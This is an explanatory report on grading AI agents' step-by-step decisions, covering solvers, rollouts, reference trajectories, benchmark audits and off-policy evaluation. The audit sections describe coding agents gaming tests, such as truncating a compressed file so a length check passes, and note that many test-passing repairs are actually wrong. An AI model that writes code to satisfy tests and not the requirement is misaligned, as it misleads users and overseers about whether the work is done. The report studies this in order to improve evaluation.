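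Zhu and colleagues limited the number of turns, but not the computation used in each one. Their results show that the trained model's advantage depends on having enough turns, but they don't show whether the model makes better use of computing time.

### Which standard to use

Optimal values are the right standard for finding errors, provided that the evaluator grades the situations the agent reached and uses only information the agent had. They show that the agent is missing a chance of success on route A. Values based on the agent's own follow-up would be higher for route B and would not show that the agent could raise its success rate to 95% by learning to follow up on A.

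To predict success, the evaluator should grade each step by how the agent itself continues from it, in situations the agent reaches on its own and with the turn limit it will have in practice. If only the overall success rate matters, running complete tasks is simpler than grading steps. These own-play values are more useful for deciding which action this particular agent should take next. "Can rerunning a task from the middle replace a solver?" explains how to estimate them.

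Both standards can improve an agent's choices. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated the values of actions from language models' internal activity, then altered that activity to favor the better action. In a small maze, they defined value by the shortest route on the part of the map the agent had seen. Success rose from 14% to 30% for one model and from 59% to 68% for a larger one. In a simulated shop, they defined value as the average reward from 40 continuations by the model itself. The larger model's reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the tasks were different, these results don't show which standard works better.

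Training needs values that distinguish useful steps from useless ones. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes rewarding each step in a math problem by how much it changes another model's chance of finishing correctly. If that other model always succeeds or always fails, whichever step it starts from, every reward is near zero. Using the trained model's own chance of finishing adds nothing to ordinary reinforcement learning, because it produces the same updates as rewarding the final answer. Setlur and colleagues got better results with a different model, which could even be weaker than the one being trained.

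Grading each step as if perfect play would follow still worked well for training on FrozenLake. When Zhu and colleagues used exact action values as step rewards, the trained model's performance became more stable across turn limits, especially short ones. These values may have been useful because of the 5% deduction per turn, which makes a detour lose value even for a perfect player. GiGPO, a training method that estimates each step's credit by comparing attempts that pass through the same situation, also helped. With a quarter of the turns, a model trained with it reached 38.4% on FrozenLake, compared with 28.7% after training on final results alone, and its steps were better than the base model's.

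BFCL has no exact step values, and GiGPO made little difference there. With a quarter of the turns, the model scored 3.4% after GiGPO training, compared with 2.5% after training on final results and 3.0% for the base model. Zhu and colleagues raised the score to 8.5% by varying the turn limit during training while still rewarding only the final result. The same change raised the quarter-limit score from 28.7% to 37.6% on FrozenLake and from 29.2% to 38.1% on coding, without reducing success at the full limit. It also improved the models' step grades on both tasks, probably because a short limit leaves less time to repair a poor early choice.

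## Which requirements of a solver do open-ended tasks fail to meet?

A solver has six requirements, and a task such as repairing software at least partly fails each one. Five of the failures have workarounds that take more time or money, or give less precise results. The sixth failure is that the payoff doesn't measure what people want. More computing power can't fix that, because a stronger solver would only get better at scoring well on the wrong measure.

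### Six requirements and one repair

A solver needs:

- a complete list of the actions available in each situation
- the consequences of each action, or their probabilities
- a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to what happens next
- a payoff that the people using the grades accept
- a definite end, from which to work backward
- a model of how any other people or programs involved will behave

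Blackjack meets all six. Even the one other party, the dealer, follows a fixed rule.

Suppose an online shop's product page crashes when a product has no reviews, because the program divides by the number of reviews. An automated test checks that the page shows a rating of 0 for such a product, and currently fails. An agent has to fix the program.

The list of possible actions is too long for a solver to search. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 60 commands for each repair of this kind, and a command can be any text. There are about 10¹⁹⁸ possible commands of 100 characters, more than the 10¹⁶⁴ nodes in the game tree of no-limit hold'em. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but even 50 sensible options per turn would allow about 10¹⁰² sequences of 60 commands. A shorter list could leave out the best repair, just as a poker solver with few bet sizes can leave out the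 best bet. An evaluator can avoid listing every action by comparing only those that agents propose, but then can't tell how far the best of these is from the best possible action.

Consequences are less of a problem. No formula predicts what an edit will do to a program, but the evaluator can usually find out by running the edited program in a copy of its software environment. This can be slow (*DynSTEER* allowed up to 600 seconds per command), and the copy has to work. *DynSTEER* drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from changes to real software projects, but kept only 39 after dropping those whose environments would not load. Running a command also shows only what that command does, so to judge its value the evaluator has to see how the repair turns out ("Can rerunning a task from the middle replace a solver?").

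A computer can save the situation exactly, including every file and everything the agent has read, but situations hardly ever repeat. A blackjack solver calculates the value of 16 against a 10 once and uses it whenever that hand comes up. In an open-ended task, one extra space in a file creates a new situation with no stored value. Evaluators can group similar situations, but they may group some that differ in an important way ("Can the value of a decision be estimated from past records?").

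A limit of 60 commands gives the attempt a definite end, but the shop will keep using the program, and a poor repair may cause trouble months later. The choice of limit also matters, since a shorter one reversed the ranking of the two models in Zhu and colleagues' coding tests.

An agent may work alone on a coding benchmark, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that such tasks come from projects where maintainers and contributors often discussed a change at length. In a real shop, the agent could ask whether the page should show 0 or "no reviews yet". A solver could calculate the value of asking only if it were given the probability of each answer. An evaluator can supply a simulated colleague, but the best policy is then only the best for dealing with that simulation.

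### Where exact references stop

*Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for coordinating agents that each have a *persona*, meaning a goal or preference they do not reveal. It compares these methods with references that have access to the personas, and it includes a setting where the list of actions becomes open-ended.

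In one game, three players each contribute one of five amounts, which gives 5³ = 125 combinations. A language model scored in advance how satisfied each player would be with every combination under each of four possible personas, producing 125 × 3 × 4 = 1,500 scores. The reference looks up all 125 combinations and picks the one with the highest total score, so no method can do better on average.

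The payoffs in this game are subjective scores from a language model. The reference can still be exact because the menu is finite, so every score could be collected beforehand and kept fixed. It is exact only for that table of scores, which may not match how real people would feel.

A haggling game also had a finite menu and payoffs from a formula, but it needed two exact references, one for the buyer's and seller's combined payoff and one for the payoff of the side being tested. The price only moves money between the two sides, so a tough bargainer can earn more for its own side than the first reference does, and only the second is an upper limit on what that side can earn.

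In the third setting, agents held open conversations, and a language model judged each one on seven dimensions. Nobody can list every possible sentence or score every conversation in advance. The researchers used two substitutes. One was an agent that knew the other side's persona, and the other was the best of five conversations by such an agent, as scored by the same judge. Here are the average scores for two of the four models tested:

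| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Best method that did not know the persona | 3.313 | 3.000 |
| Agent that knew the persona | 3.294 | 2.920 |
| Best of five conversations by that agent | 3.712 | 3.467 |

Knowing the persona did not produce a ceiling, because the agent still had to find the right words. The best-of-five score isn't a ceiling either, since a sixth conversation might score higher. It also benefits from luck in the judging. If all five conversations were equally good and the judge's scores varied only by chance, following a bell curve, the highest would still average about 1.16 standard deviations above the conversations' true score. Shi, Wang and colleagues accordingly do not treat either substitute as a strict upper bound. (For the reliability of such judges, see "Can people or models grade each step reliably?")

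### When the payoff is wrong

Suppose a solver could try every possible repair to the shop's page. If the payoff is 1 when the test passes and 0 otherwise, the solver would assign zero decision loss to code that shows a rating of 0 only for the product used in the test. It would have calculated the loss correctly, but the page would still crash for every other product without reviews.

Searching more candidates can make this problem worse. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of programs and agents that repair code. In one study of older repair programs, wrong repairs that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Programs that accepted an early passing repair found fewer correct repairs when they had more candidates to search.

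In another study, two language models revised their repairs using tests that a model had written. After revision, 22 more of each model's repairs passed those tests. But the number that passed them and failed the benchmark's hidden tests also rose, by 14 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 13 for GPT-4o, so about 60% of the apparent gain was false.

A lot of wrong work passes even hidden tests. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) audited 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, a language model looked for requirements in the task description that the agent might have missed, and wrote new tests for them. It kept a test only if the benchmark's own reference solution passed it. A second model then checked that the task description required the behavior being tested. The audit rejected any attempt that failed a test meeting both conditions.

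| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Share rejected by the audit | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| All five | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

In one rejected attempt, the benchmark's test checked only that a compressed file was shorter than another one. When the file was too long, the agent's code cut off the end. The result was no longer a valid compressed file, but it passed the test.

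How many attempts the audit rejects depends on what counts as a requirement. Yao and colleagues also tried a version that used less computing by reusing each new test on every attempt at the same task. On three benchmarks, this version rejected 1,863 of 2,931 passing attempts, while the full audit rejected 1,265. Only about half of the reduced version's rejections matched the full audit's. The researchers mainly blame task descriptions that leave requirements unclear. Using more computing to produce more tests can't settle what an unclear description was supposed to mean.

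The corrected success rates may also be too low, because the audit did not include a check for correct work among the failed attempts, and there is probably a good deal of it. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five software engineers then reviewed each one. They found 249 broken, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more engineers chose weak tests as the main problem than any other fault. Most of the other broken tasks had faults that can make correct work fail, such as tests for details missing from the description. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specified one space and the hidden test required two.

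An earlier audit found such a fault in a SWE-bench Verified task that asks for type hints to appear in a diagram. The hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description does not mention, so a working repair that uses another name fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious problems in 59.4% of 138 audited tasks. This rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently.

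Agents trained on the original project may know such hidden details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, so the tests were partly measuring memory.

Adding tests can catch more incorrect solutions but also cause correct ones to be rejected. In a stricter version of SWE-bench Verified, the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to details of the reference solution, according to its makers' own check. People often can't tell whether a solution is correct either. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, people inspected 77 repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests but behaved differently from the developers' own. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the remaining 51. Evaluators should therefore report uncertain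 cases separately.

### Matching a recorded solution

The simplest replacement for a solver is to record one successful attempt and score how closely the agent follows it. This works badly when a task has several good solutions. Wu and colleagues describe a study of 177 correct program repairs in which 45 differed from the developers' versions, and some changed a different part of the program.

There are at least two good ways to repair the shop's page. Suppose the recorded attempt has five steps: run the test, read the page code, read the rating code, change the rating code to return 0 when there are no reviews, and run the test again. A first agent runs the test, reads the page code, changes the page code to show 0 when there are no reviews, and runs the test again. This repair is correct and takes one fewer step. A second agent follows the recorded steps but makes the rating code return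 5 instead of 0. The test fails again, and the agent stops.

| What earns credit | First agent (correct repair) | Second agent (wrong repair) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same step in the same position | 40% | 80% |
| The same tool used on the same file, in any order | 60% | 100% |
| The same tool, in any order | 80% | 100% |
| Checkpoints: saw the test fail, changed the program, saw the test pass | 100% | 67% |

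The first three rows score the wrong repair higher. *Exact matching* penalizes the first agent for skipping a file it did not need, and again because its later steps are out of position. *Tool-call matching*, in the second and third rows, ignores order and compares only which tools the agent used and, if the evaluator chooses, what it used them on. Looser rules raise the first agent's score but also hide the second agent's mistake.

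Tool-call scores also depend on how the software pairs the calls. Suppose the recording requires two calls, one that reads any file and one that reads the rating code, and the agent reads the rating code and then the page code. A program that takes the first match it finds may pair the rating code with "any file", leaving the second requirement unmet. A program that finds the best overall pairing gives full credit. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) identifies several evaluation tools that use the first method and presents one that uses the second. The new tool also accepts several reference routes, but the paper cautions that such scores measure how closely an agent follows a reference, not whether it completed the task.

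Evaluators can widen the reference in other ways. *GISAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on mapping tasks, compares tools by what they accomplish instead of by name. It still uses the result only as a diagnostic, because nobody has a formal measure that covers all equally valid routes. *DetourBench* (2026) describes CORE, a method that uses a list of acceptable routes checked by people. CORE can't give an efficiency score to an agent that finishes in fewer steps than every listed route, so the first agent would get no efficiency score if the five-step recording were the only route listed.

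*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal et al., 2026) merges successful attempts at the same task into one branching reference. It required at least five successes per task, which only 47 of its 60 tasks had, so the hardest tasks are the least likely to have a reference. It labels 10.7% of 1,136 successful attempts "Lucky Passes" because they involved repeated errors, blind retries or missing checks. These attempts are untidy, but they don't necessarily contain bad decisions. Trying several quick fixes may be sensible if running a test takes little time or compute. The merged reference can also include untidy attempts and wrong repairs that passed the tests.

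*Checkpoints* avoid much of this by requiring certain results without prescribing how to reach them. They rank the two shop repairs correctly, but only because none of them requires changing a particular file. If the second checkpoint were "changed the rating code", both agents would score 67%.

Someone therefore has to know what every good solution must include. *DynSTEER* has a language model draft about six plans from the task description and keeps the steps that appear in most of them as checkpoints. If four of six plans changed the rating code, that step could become a requirement, and the page repair would fail it. On ToolSandbox, a set of tool-use tasks, the checkpoints agreed fairly well with experts' checkpoints, with an F1 score of 82.9% (F1 accounts for both missed and unnecessary items). The method also lists forbidden actions, such as deletions that can't be undone, but it found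 only 75.3% of those the experts had marked.

Checkpoints also don't give the value of a decision. Reaching two of three doesn't mean the agent has a 67% chance of success. An agent can also do harm between checkpoints without losing credit, unless the evaluator has forbidden that action. Checkpoints don't correct a bad payoff either, so code that shows 0 only for the tested product passes all three.

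The table lists what an evaluator can still use when each requirement is missing:

| Missing requirement | What goes wrong in the code repair | Substitutes that can still work |
|---|---|---|
| List of actions | Any text can be a command | Compare only actions that agents propose, or build a task with a short menu |
| Known consequences | No formula predicts what an edit will do | Rerun the task from a saved copy |
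| Situations that recur | Almost every half-finished repair is new | Save exact copies for reruns, or group similar situations in past records |
| Agreed payoff | Tests accept wrong repairs and reject correct ones | Clarify the requirements, check the tests against several correct and incorrect repairs, and have people review disputed cases |
| Definite end | Harm may appear after the attempt is over | Set a limit that matches real use, and check later for damage to other features |
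| Model of other parties | Nobody knows how a colleague would answer a question | Use a fixed simulated person and limit conclusions to that simulation, or have real people take part |

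## Can rerunning a task from the middle replace a solver?

Rerunning can replace a solver when the evaluator can restore the task exactly and mainly cares about large mistakes. The evaluator returns to a decision, tries each option and counts how often the task then succeeds. This estimates each action's value when a particular policy finishes the task, not its value under best play. A good action can get a poor grade if that policy can't follow it up. Detecting small differences between actions can take tens of thousands of runs.

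### Estimating an action value

Suppose the agent repairing the online shop's product page has seen the test fail and can now edit either the page code or the rating code. To compare the two edits, the evaluator:

1. restores the files, running programs and conversation to their state just before the choice
2. makes one of the edits
3. lets a continuation policy, such as the agent itself, work until the task ends, and records whether it succeeded
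4. repeats this many times for each edit, always starting from the saved state
5. compares the two success rates

Each continuation is a *rollout*. If 11 of 16 rollouts succeed after the first edit and 9 of 16 after the second, the estimated action values are 0.69 and 0.56. With success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 16) ≈ 0.18

The measured difference of 0.125 is smaller than that, so 16 rollouts per edit aren't enough to tell which edit is better. The table gives the number of rollouts needed for a difference to equal two standard errors, and the total for an attempt with 30 steps and two options at each step.

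| Difference in success rate | Rollouts per action | Rollouts for the whole attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 48,000 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 12,000 |
| 0.20 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 0.30 | 23 | 1,380 |

If a rollout takes five minutes, 48,000 of them would take 100 machines 40 hours. Outcomes vary less when the success rate is near 0 or 1, so fewer rollouts are needed. At a success rate of 0.95, about 150 rollouts per action are enough to detect a difference of 0.05.

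Estimating an average over many decisions takes far fewer rollouts than grading each decision reliably. For each of 1,000 independent decisions, the evaluator could run one rollout for the action taken and one for an alternative chosen in advance. The average difference would have a standard error of about 0.02.

The evaluator has to choose the alternative in advance because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, as with the best-of-five conversations. If five actions each lead to success half the time and get 16 rollouts each, whichever one the agent picks will appear to have lowered its chance of success by about 0.15 on average, even though all five are equally good. Splitting the rollouts in half, as Foster did with the models' answers, avoids this bias.

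### Rollouts in mathematical reasoning

Restoring the state is easy when a language model is solving a math problem, because the state is just the problem and the text written so far. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this in *Math-Shepherd* to label the steps of written solutions without paying people to do it. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, they had a second model, the *completer*, finish the solution eight times from each step. They then trained a process reward model on the labels.

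The completions can be turned into a soft label, which is the share that reach the correct answer, or a hard label, which is 1 if any of them do and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues labeled 160 steps by hand, and hard labels from four completions agreed with the hand labels 86% of the time, but agreement fell with more completions. If each completion has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step, the hard label has a 34% chance of marking that step correct with four completions, 57% with eight and 81% with 16. Soft labels don't have this problem, and they moved closer to the hand labels as the number of completions rose.

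The labels also depended on the completer. Larger completers produced better labels, and a completer whose training data left out the test questions did much worse. *SCAN* (2025) points out that such a label measures the completer's chance of finishing correctly, not whether the step is correct. A completer may fail after a correct step or recover from a wrong one.

The labels were still useful for training. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the language model Mistral-7B solved 28.6% before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, it solved 31.3% with a reward model that scored only whole solutions and 33.0% with one that scored each step.

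*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) used rollouts during training. It ran nine from each step of a solution, using the model being trained to finish the solution, and credited each step with the change in the estimated success rate. The usual method trains a second network, the value network, to predict these success rates. To compare the two methods, the paper ran 256 rollouts from each step and treated the average as the true value. In picking the best of five possible next steps, the value network did little better than chance for most of training, while nine rollouts usually found the best one.

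Estimates from nine rollouts were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, probably because most true values were close to 0 or 1. At a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.17, and the closest possible estimates, 4/9 and 5/9, are both more than 0.05 away. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps barely changed the chance of success, so an evaluator who reruns every step will spend most of the rollouts on steps that made little difference.

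The extra rollouts made each round of training take up to twice as long for a larger model and five times as long for a smaller one. But the models learned more from each round, so the larger model matched the usual method's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time, and the smaller one in about one-third. Other researchers are trying to improve the value network instead, as *TPPO* (2026) does, because a value network needs no extra rollouts.

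Setlur and colleagues, who reward each step by how much it changes another model's chance of finishing, call that other model a *prover*. In symbols, the reward is the prover's progress,

A_μ(s, a) = Q_μ(s, a) − V_μ(s)

where μ is the prover. A strong prover might solve a problem 90% of the time whether or not the model has just restated the question. Rewarding the action value would give the restatement 0.9, while rewarding progress gives it 0. Progress is still not a decision loss, because it compares the action with what the prover would do on average, not with the best available action.

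### Finding the step that made the difference

Agent developers often want to know which step caused a failure. One method is to resample the agent's action at each step, continue from there and measure how often the task succeeds. This can make an irrelevant step look decisive, because every later step is also resampled.

Suppose step 2 of an attempt has no effect on the result. At step 6, the agent picks the right tool half the time, and picking the wrong one guarantees failure. Nothing else can go wrong. In the recorded attempt, the agent picked the wrong tool and failed.

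| Where the rerun starts | Success after redrawing the action | Success after repeating the original action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Step 6 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |

Redrawing step 2 makes the attempt succeed as often as redrawing step 6, because both give the agent another chance to pick the right tool. The evaluator can tell the two steps apart only by also rerunning the task with the original action.

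*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) blames the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) proves that in one four-step example, an irrelevant step and the decisive one have exactly the same measured effect in every run. Mahale partly fixes this by reusing the random numbers from the original attempt for all later steps, which makes the effect of an irrelevant step exactly zero. But in about one run in ten, the decisive step's effect is also zero, because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancel.

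Using the same random numbers to test two actions can also reduce the number of rollouts needed. If the actions' results then correlate at 0.5, the evaluator needs only half as many. This is easy for simulated events, such as the customers who arrive at a shop, but harder for the model's own choices, because companies that host models can't guarantee the same output twice, even at the setting that always picks the most likely word.

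*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses the comparison in the table's last column. It tested how well 13 models could find and fix mistakes in 62 failed attempts at simulated office work for an online retailer. Each model read a failed attempt, then chose one step and a replacement action. The original agent then continued the task five times after the replacement and five times after its own action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

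In the control, restarting at a random step and repeating the agent's own action led to success 27.7% of the time, without any correction. Replacements chosen by the top-scoring model, Grok 4.7, led to success 55.8% of the time, 51.3 percentage points more than the original actions at the same steps. No two of the 13 models had a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons.

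Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent repeated reliably, and these become scarce as agents improve. In 210 attempts by a stronger agent, they found only three failures that it repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts. On replay, the agent recovered from those three 60% to 80% of the time without help. For an agent like this, a failed attempt may contain no single mistake that a rerun can identify with confidence.

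### Intervening at every step

*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of help at every step except the last. It uses 1,864 attempts by two language models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The tasks were writing code that operates simulated apps (AppWorld), doing household chores in a text game (ALFWorld) and shopping in a simulated store (WebShop).

At each step, the study tested four kinds of help: the agent's own model reflected on its progress, a critic checked the work, a stronger model wrote the next action, or an adviser gave guidance based on past failures. After each kind of help, the agent continued to the end of the task. The study ran about 82,000 of these continuations, or 44 per attempt.

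Help often made results worse. In AppWorld attempts that had originally succeeded, intervening at a random step lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best place to help also depended on the kind of help. Across the four kinds, correlations were moderate for which failed attempts could be rescued (0.17 to 0.66) but very weak for which step to choose (0.02 to 0.19). Some of the differences between kinds may be noise, since each combination of step and kind of help seems to have had only one continuation.

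Li and colleagues then trained a monitor to predict from the agent's uncertainty where guidance would help, and tested it on other tasks. It could return to an earlier step after an attempt had ended, without knowing whether the attempt had succeeded. They also measured what happened when the agent simply restarted from the same step without guidance:

| Task and agent | Success without the monitor | Success with it | Gain in points | Gain beyond a plain restart |
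|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0% | 73.4% | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5% | 66.5% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5% | 85.2% | 10.7 | 5.0 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5% | 78.4% | 25.9 | 17.3 |

On ALFWorld, restarting alone accounted for about half of Gemma's gain and a third of Qwen's. On AppWorld, restarting without guidance slightly lowered the scores, so the effect of the guidance was slightly larger than the overall gain.

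Intervening often worked best at a different step from the one with the error. In AppWorld attempts that could be rescued, the first step that a judge marked as wrong was usually in the last third of the attempt, while help worked best in the middle. These results measure the value of an intervention, not the decision loss of the agent's own action. An agent may have chosen well at a step where good advice would still have helped.

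### What the saved copy leaves out

A rerun is only valid if the saved copy includes everything that affects what happens next. For an agent, the transcript isn't enough, because it doesn't contain the files, databases, login sessions and background programs the agent has changed. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services as limits on comparing reruns. Another survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), says that even for plain text, feeding the words back to a model can differ from resuming its original computation. It recommends reporting how much results vary when nothing has been changed.

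Canale and Soulis's program tests the copy by repeating every recorded action up to the chosen step and checking that each response matches the original exactly. A mismatch means that something is missing from the copy, but a perfect match doesn't guarantee that later responses will match.

An evaluator can test alternatives to an action that the agent can't undo, as long as the evaluator can undo it. In Canale and Soulis's simulated shop, a refund is final for the agent, but the evaluator can restore the shop's records and try something else. A real refund, a sent email or a deleted customer account can't be tested this way, so Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools.

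Live websites change between reruns. If an evaluator tests one action in the morning and another in the afternoon, a price change could explain the difference in results. Alternating the two actions spreads such changes over both, but it doesn't recreate the page the agent originally saw. The reruns can also affect each other, for example if one buys the last ticket.

People can't be reset either, since they remember questions they have already answered. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's replies and then replays the user's original messages. This isolates the effect of the reply on the model's later behavior, but the user can't react to the change. If the original reply offered a choice of colors and the new one doesn't, the user's next message may still be "the blue one". A simulated user could react, but the estimate would then depend on the simulation (see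 "Can the value of a decision be estimated from past records?").

A perfect copy causes a different problem, because it also preserves facts that the agent didn't know. In the game with a prize in one of two boxes, suppose the evaluator saves a copy with the prize on the left. Opening the left box at once succeeds in every rerun and gets a value of 1, while looking first gets 0.9 after the penalty. The lucky guess gets the better grade, just as it did with the clairvoyant reference. To grade the decision fairly, the evaluator has to redraw the prize's location before each rerun, consistent with what the agent had seen. That is possible in a task built from known probabilities, but in a real software project the bug is in one particular file, and nobody knows how likely it was to be in any of the others.

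### Which policy should finish the task?

Using the agent itself as the continuation policy shows which action gives that agent the best chance of success, but the result may not hold once the agent changes (see "Why can an agent choose worse-graded steps and succeed more often?"). A fixed policy lets the evaluator compare several agents by the same standard, but that standard may suit some of them better than others.

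If the policy that plays out the rest of a task is weak, rerunning can undervalue actions whose benefit depends on skill later. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *UNO Arena for Evaluating Sequential Decision-Making Capability of Large Language Models*, valued each legal move in the card game UNO by how often the player won when everyone played randomly afterwards. Wild cards can be played at any time, and the researchers advise players to save them for as long as possible. A random player doesn't know when to use a saved wild card, so these rollouts probably undervalue saving it.

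The estimates still carried some information. GPT-4 won 63.2% of 500 games against a random player. At important decisions with two options, it chose the one with the higher estimated value 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the six players tested this way, those that won more games tended to agree with the rollouts more often.

A very strong continuation policy can hide mistakes instead, because it recovers from nearly all of them. If it succeeds 99% of the time after either shop edit, the rollouts will show almost no difference between the edits, even if the original agent would have failed after one of them. If the budget allows, an evaluator can run both the agent and a stronger policy from the same point. If the two do better after different edits, the agent's main problem is how it follows up, which a single grade for the edit would not show.

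### Using fewer rollouts

Agent rollouts usually take longer than rollouts in mathematics because the agent has to wait for its environment. In *STEP*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) timed 256 attempts at computer tasks, totaling 3,856 turns. Completing the attempts took about 8.5 times as long as generating the model's replies for all those turns in parallel, without the environment. A faster model would therefore save less time than expected.

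The most direct way to reduce the number of rollouts is to test fewer steps. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* describes AgentDebug, which identifies critical errors and reruns the attempt with feedback, and DoVer, which tests a suspected cause by changing it and rerunning. Testing three suspected steps instead of 30 would cut the number of rollouts from 48,000 to 4,800. By contrast, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests everything a search agent saw by removing each of ten documents in turn at every search. With five searches, that takes 50 reruns even if each document is removed only once.

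Li and colleagues' results show that choosing a step on suspicion can lead to the wrong one. It is safer to run a few rollouts at every step, then run the rest where the differences look largest. The final estimate should use only the later rollouts, because the early ones helped to select the step.

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a shortcut for grading written solutions in which every step before the first wrong one counts as correct and every step after it counts as wrong. If errors are never repaired, an evaluator can find the first wrong step by testing the middle step and repeatedly halving the range, which takes about five tests for 30 steps. The shortcut is unreliable for agents that notice a failed command and correct it.

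Evaluators can also pool attempts that pass through the same situation, as the training method GiGPO does. This works best where situations recur, as in a maze or the menus of an app, and rarely helps in code repair. Chen and colleagues examined 100 failed computer tasks and found that 78 contained sequences of steps that also appeared in successful attempts.

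## Can the value of a decision be estimated from past records?

Past records can give a rough value for a decision if they contain many examples of each option in similar situations, along with the facts that led to each choice. An evaluator can use these estimates to identify some clear mistakes, but many decisions are too rare to grade or have options too close in value. Records are often all an evaluator has when the decisions affected real patients or customers, because nobody can rerun those cases (see "Can rerunning a task from the middle replace a solver?").

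*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of choices made by one policy (the old policy) to estimate how well a different policy (the new policy) would have done.

### Reweighting the records

Suppose an online shop's support agent answers complaints at random, with a refund 80% of the time and a replacement 20% of the time. In 1,000 records, 400 of the 800 customers who got a refund were satisfied, as were 180 of the 200 who got a replacement, for an overall rate of 58%. The shop wants to know what share of customers would be satisfied under a new policy that offers refunds 20% of the time and replacements 80%.

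The new policy would choose replacements four times as often, so each replacement in the records should count four times. In general, the weight of a record is

w = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Refunds get a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The estimate for the new policy is therefore (400 × 0.25 + 180 × 4) / 1,000 = 82%.

This method is called *importance weighting*. It works because action a appears in the records with probability π_old(a | s), which cancels the bottom of the fraction:

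Σₐ π_old(a | s) × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)] × Q(s, a) = Σₐ π_new(a | s) × Q(s, a)

The right-hand side is the new policy's value. The estimate is unbiased if the old policy's probabilities are correct and the old policy had some chance of taking any action that the new one might take.

If the old policy never offered store credit, there are no records of it to reweight. Suppose a new policy offers refunds 70% of the time and store credit 30%. Refunds would satisfy 0.7 × 50% = 35% of all customers, and store credit could satisfy anywhere from none to all of the other 30%. From the records, we can tell only that the total is between 35% and 65%. We could narrow this range with a model based on the assumption that customers like store credit about as much as refunds, but we can't use the records to test that assumption.

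### Why the weights become unstable

For a task with several steps, an attempt's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. Suppose the old policy chose between two options by a coin flip at each step, and the new policy always picks the first. An attempt that took the first option at all n steps gets a weight of 2ⁿ, and every other attempt gets zero. The table shows the *effective sample size* of 1,000 recorded attempts, which is roughly the number of unweighted attempts that would give an equally precise estimate.

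| Steps | New policy always picks the first option | New policy picks it 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 962 |
| 5 | 31 | 822 |
| 10 | 1 | 676 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 456 |

With ten steps, a matching attempt has a weight of 1,024. If the new policy's true success rate is 50%, the 1,000 records have a 61% chance of containing no matching success, which gives an estimate of 0%. A single matching success gives an estimate of 102%. The method is right on average, but it can't produce an estimate between 0% and 102%.

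Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of attempts keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%. This version, *weighted importance sampling*, is biased in small samples. For example, if only one attempt matches, the estimate is that attempt's result.

Estimating the value of one changed decision is easier than estimating the value of a whole new policy. If the old policy makes all the later choices, the importance ratios for those choices are 1, and only the ratio for the changed decision remains. The result estimates the action's value when the old policy plays on afterward, so it has the same limits as a rollout by that policy.

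### Fourth down in American football

Football analysts have graded decisions from records for decades. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. On fourth down, it usually kicks, either for a field goal worth three points or to send the ball far from its own end (a punt). It can instead "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponent gets the ball where the play ended.

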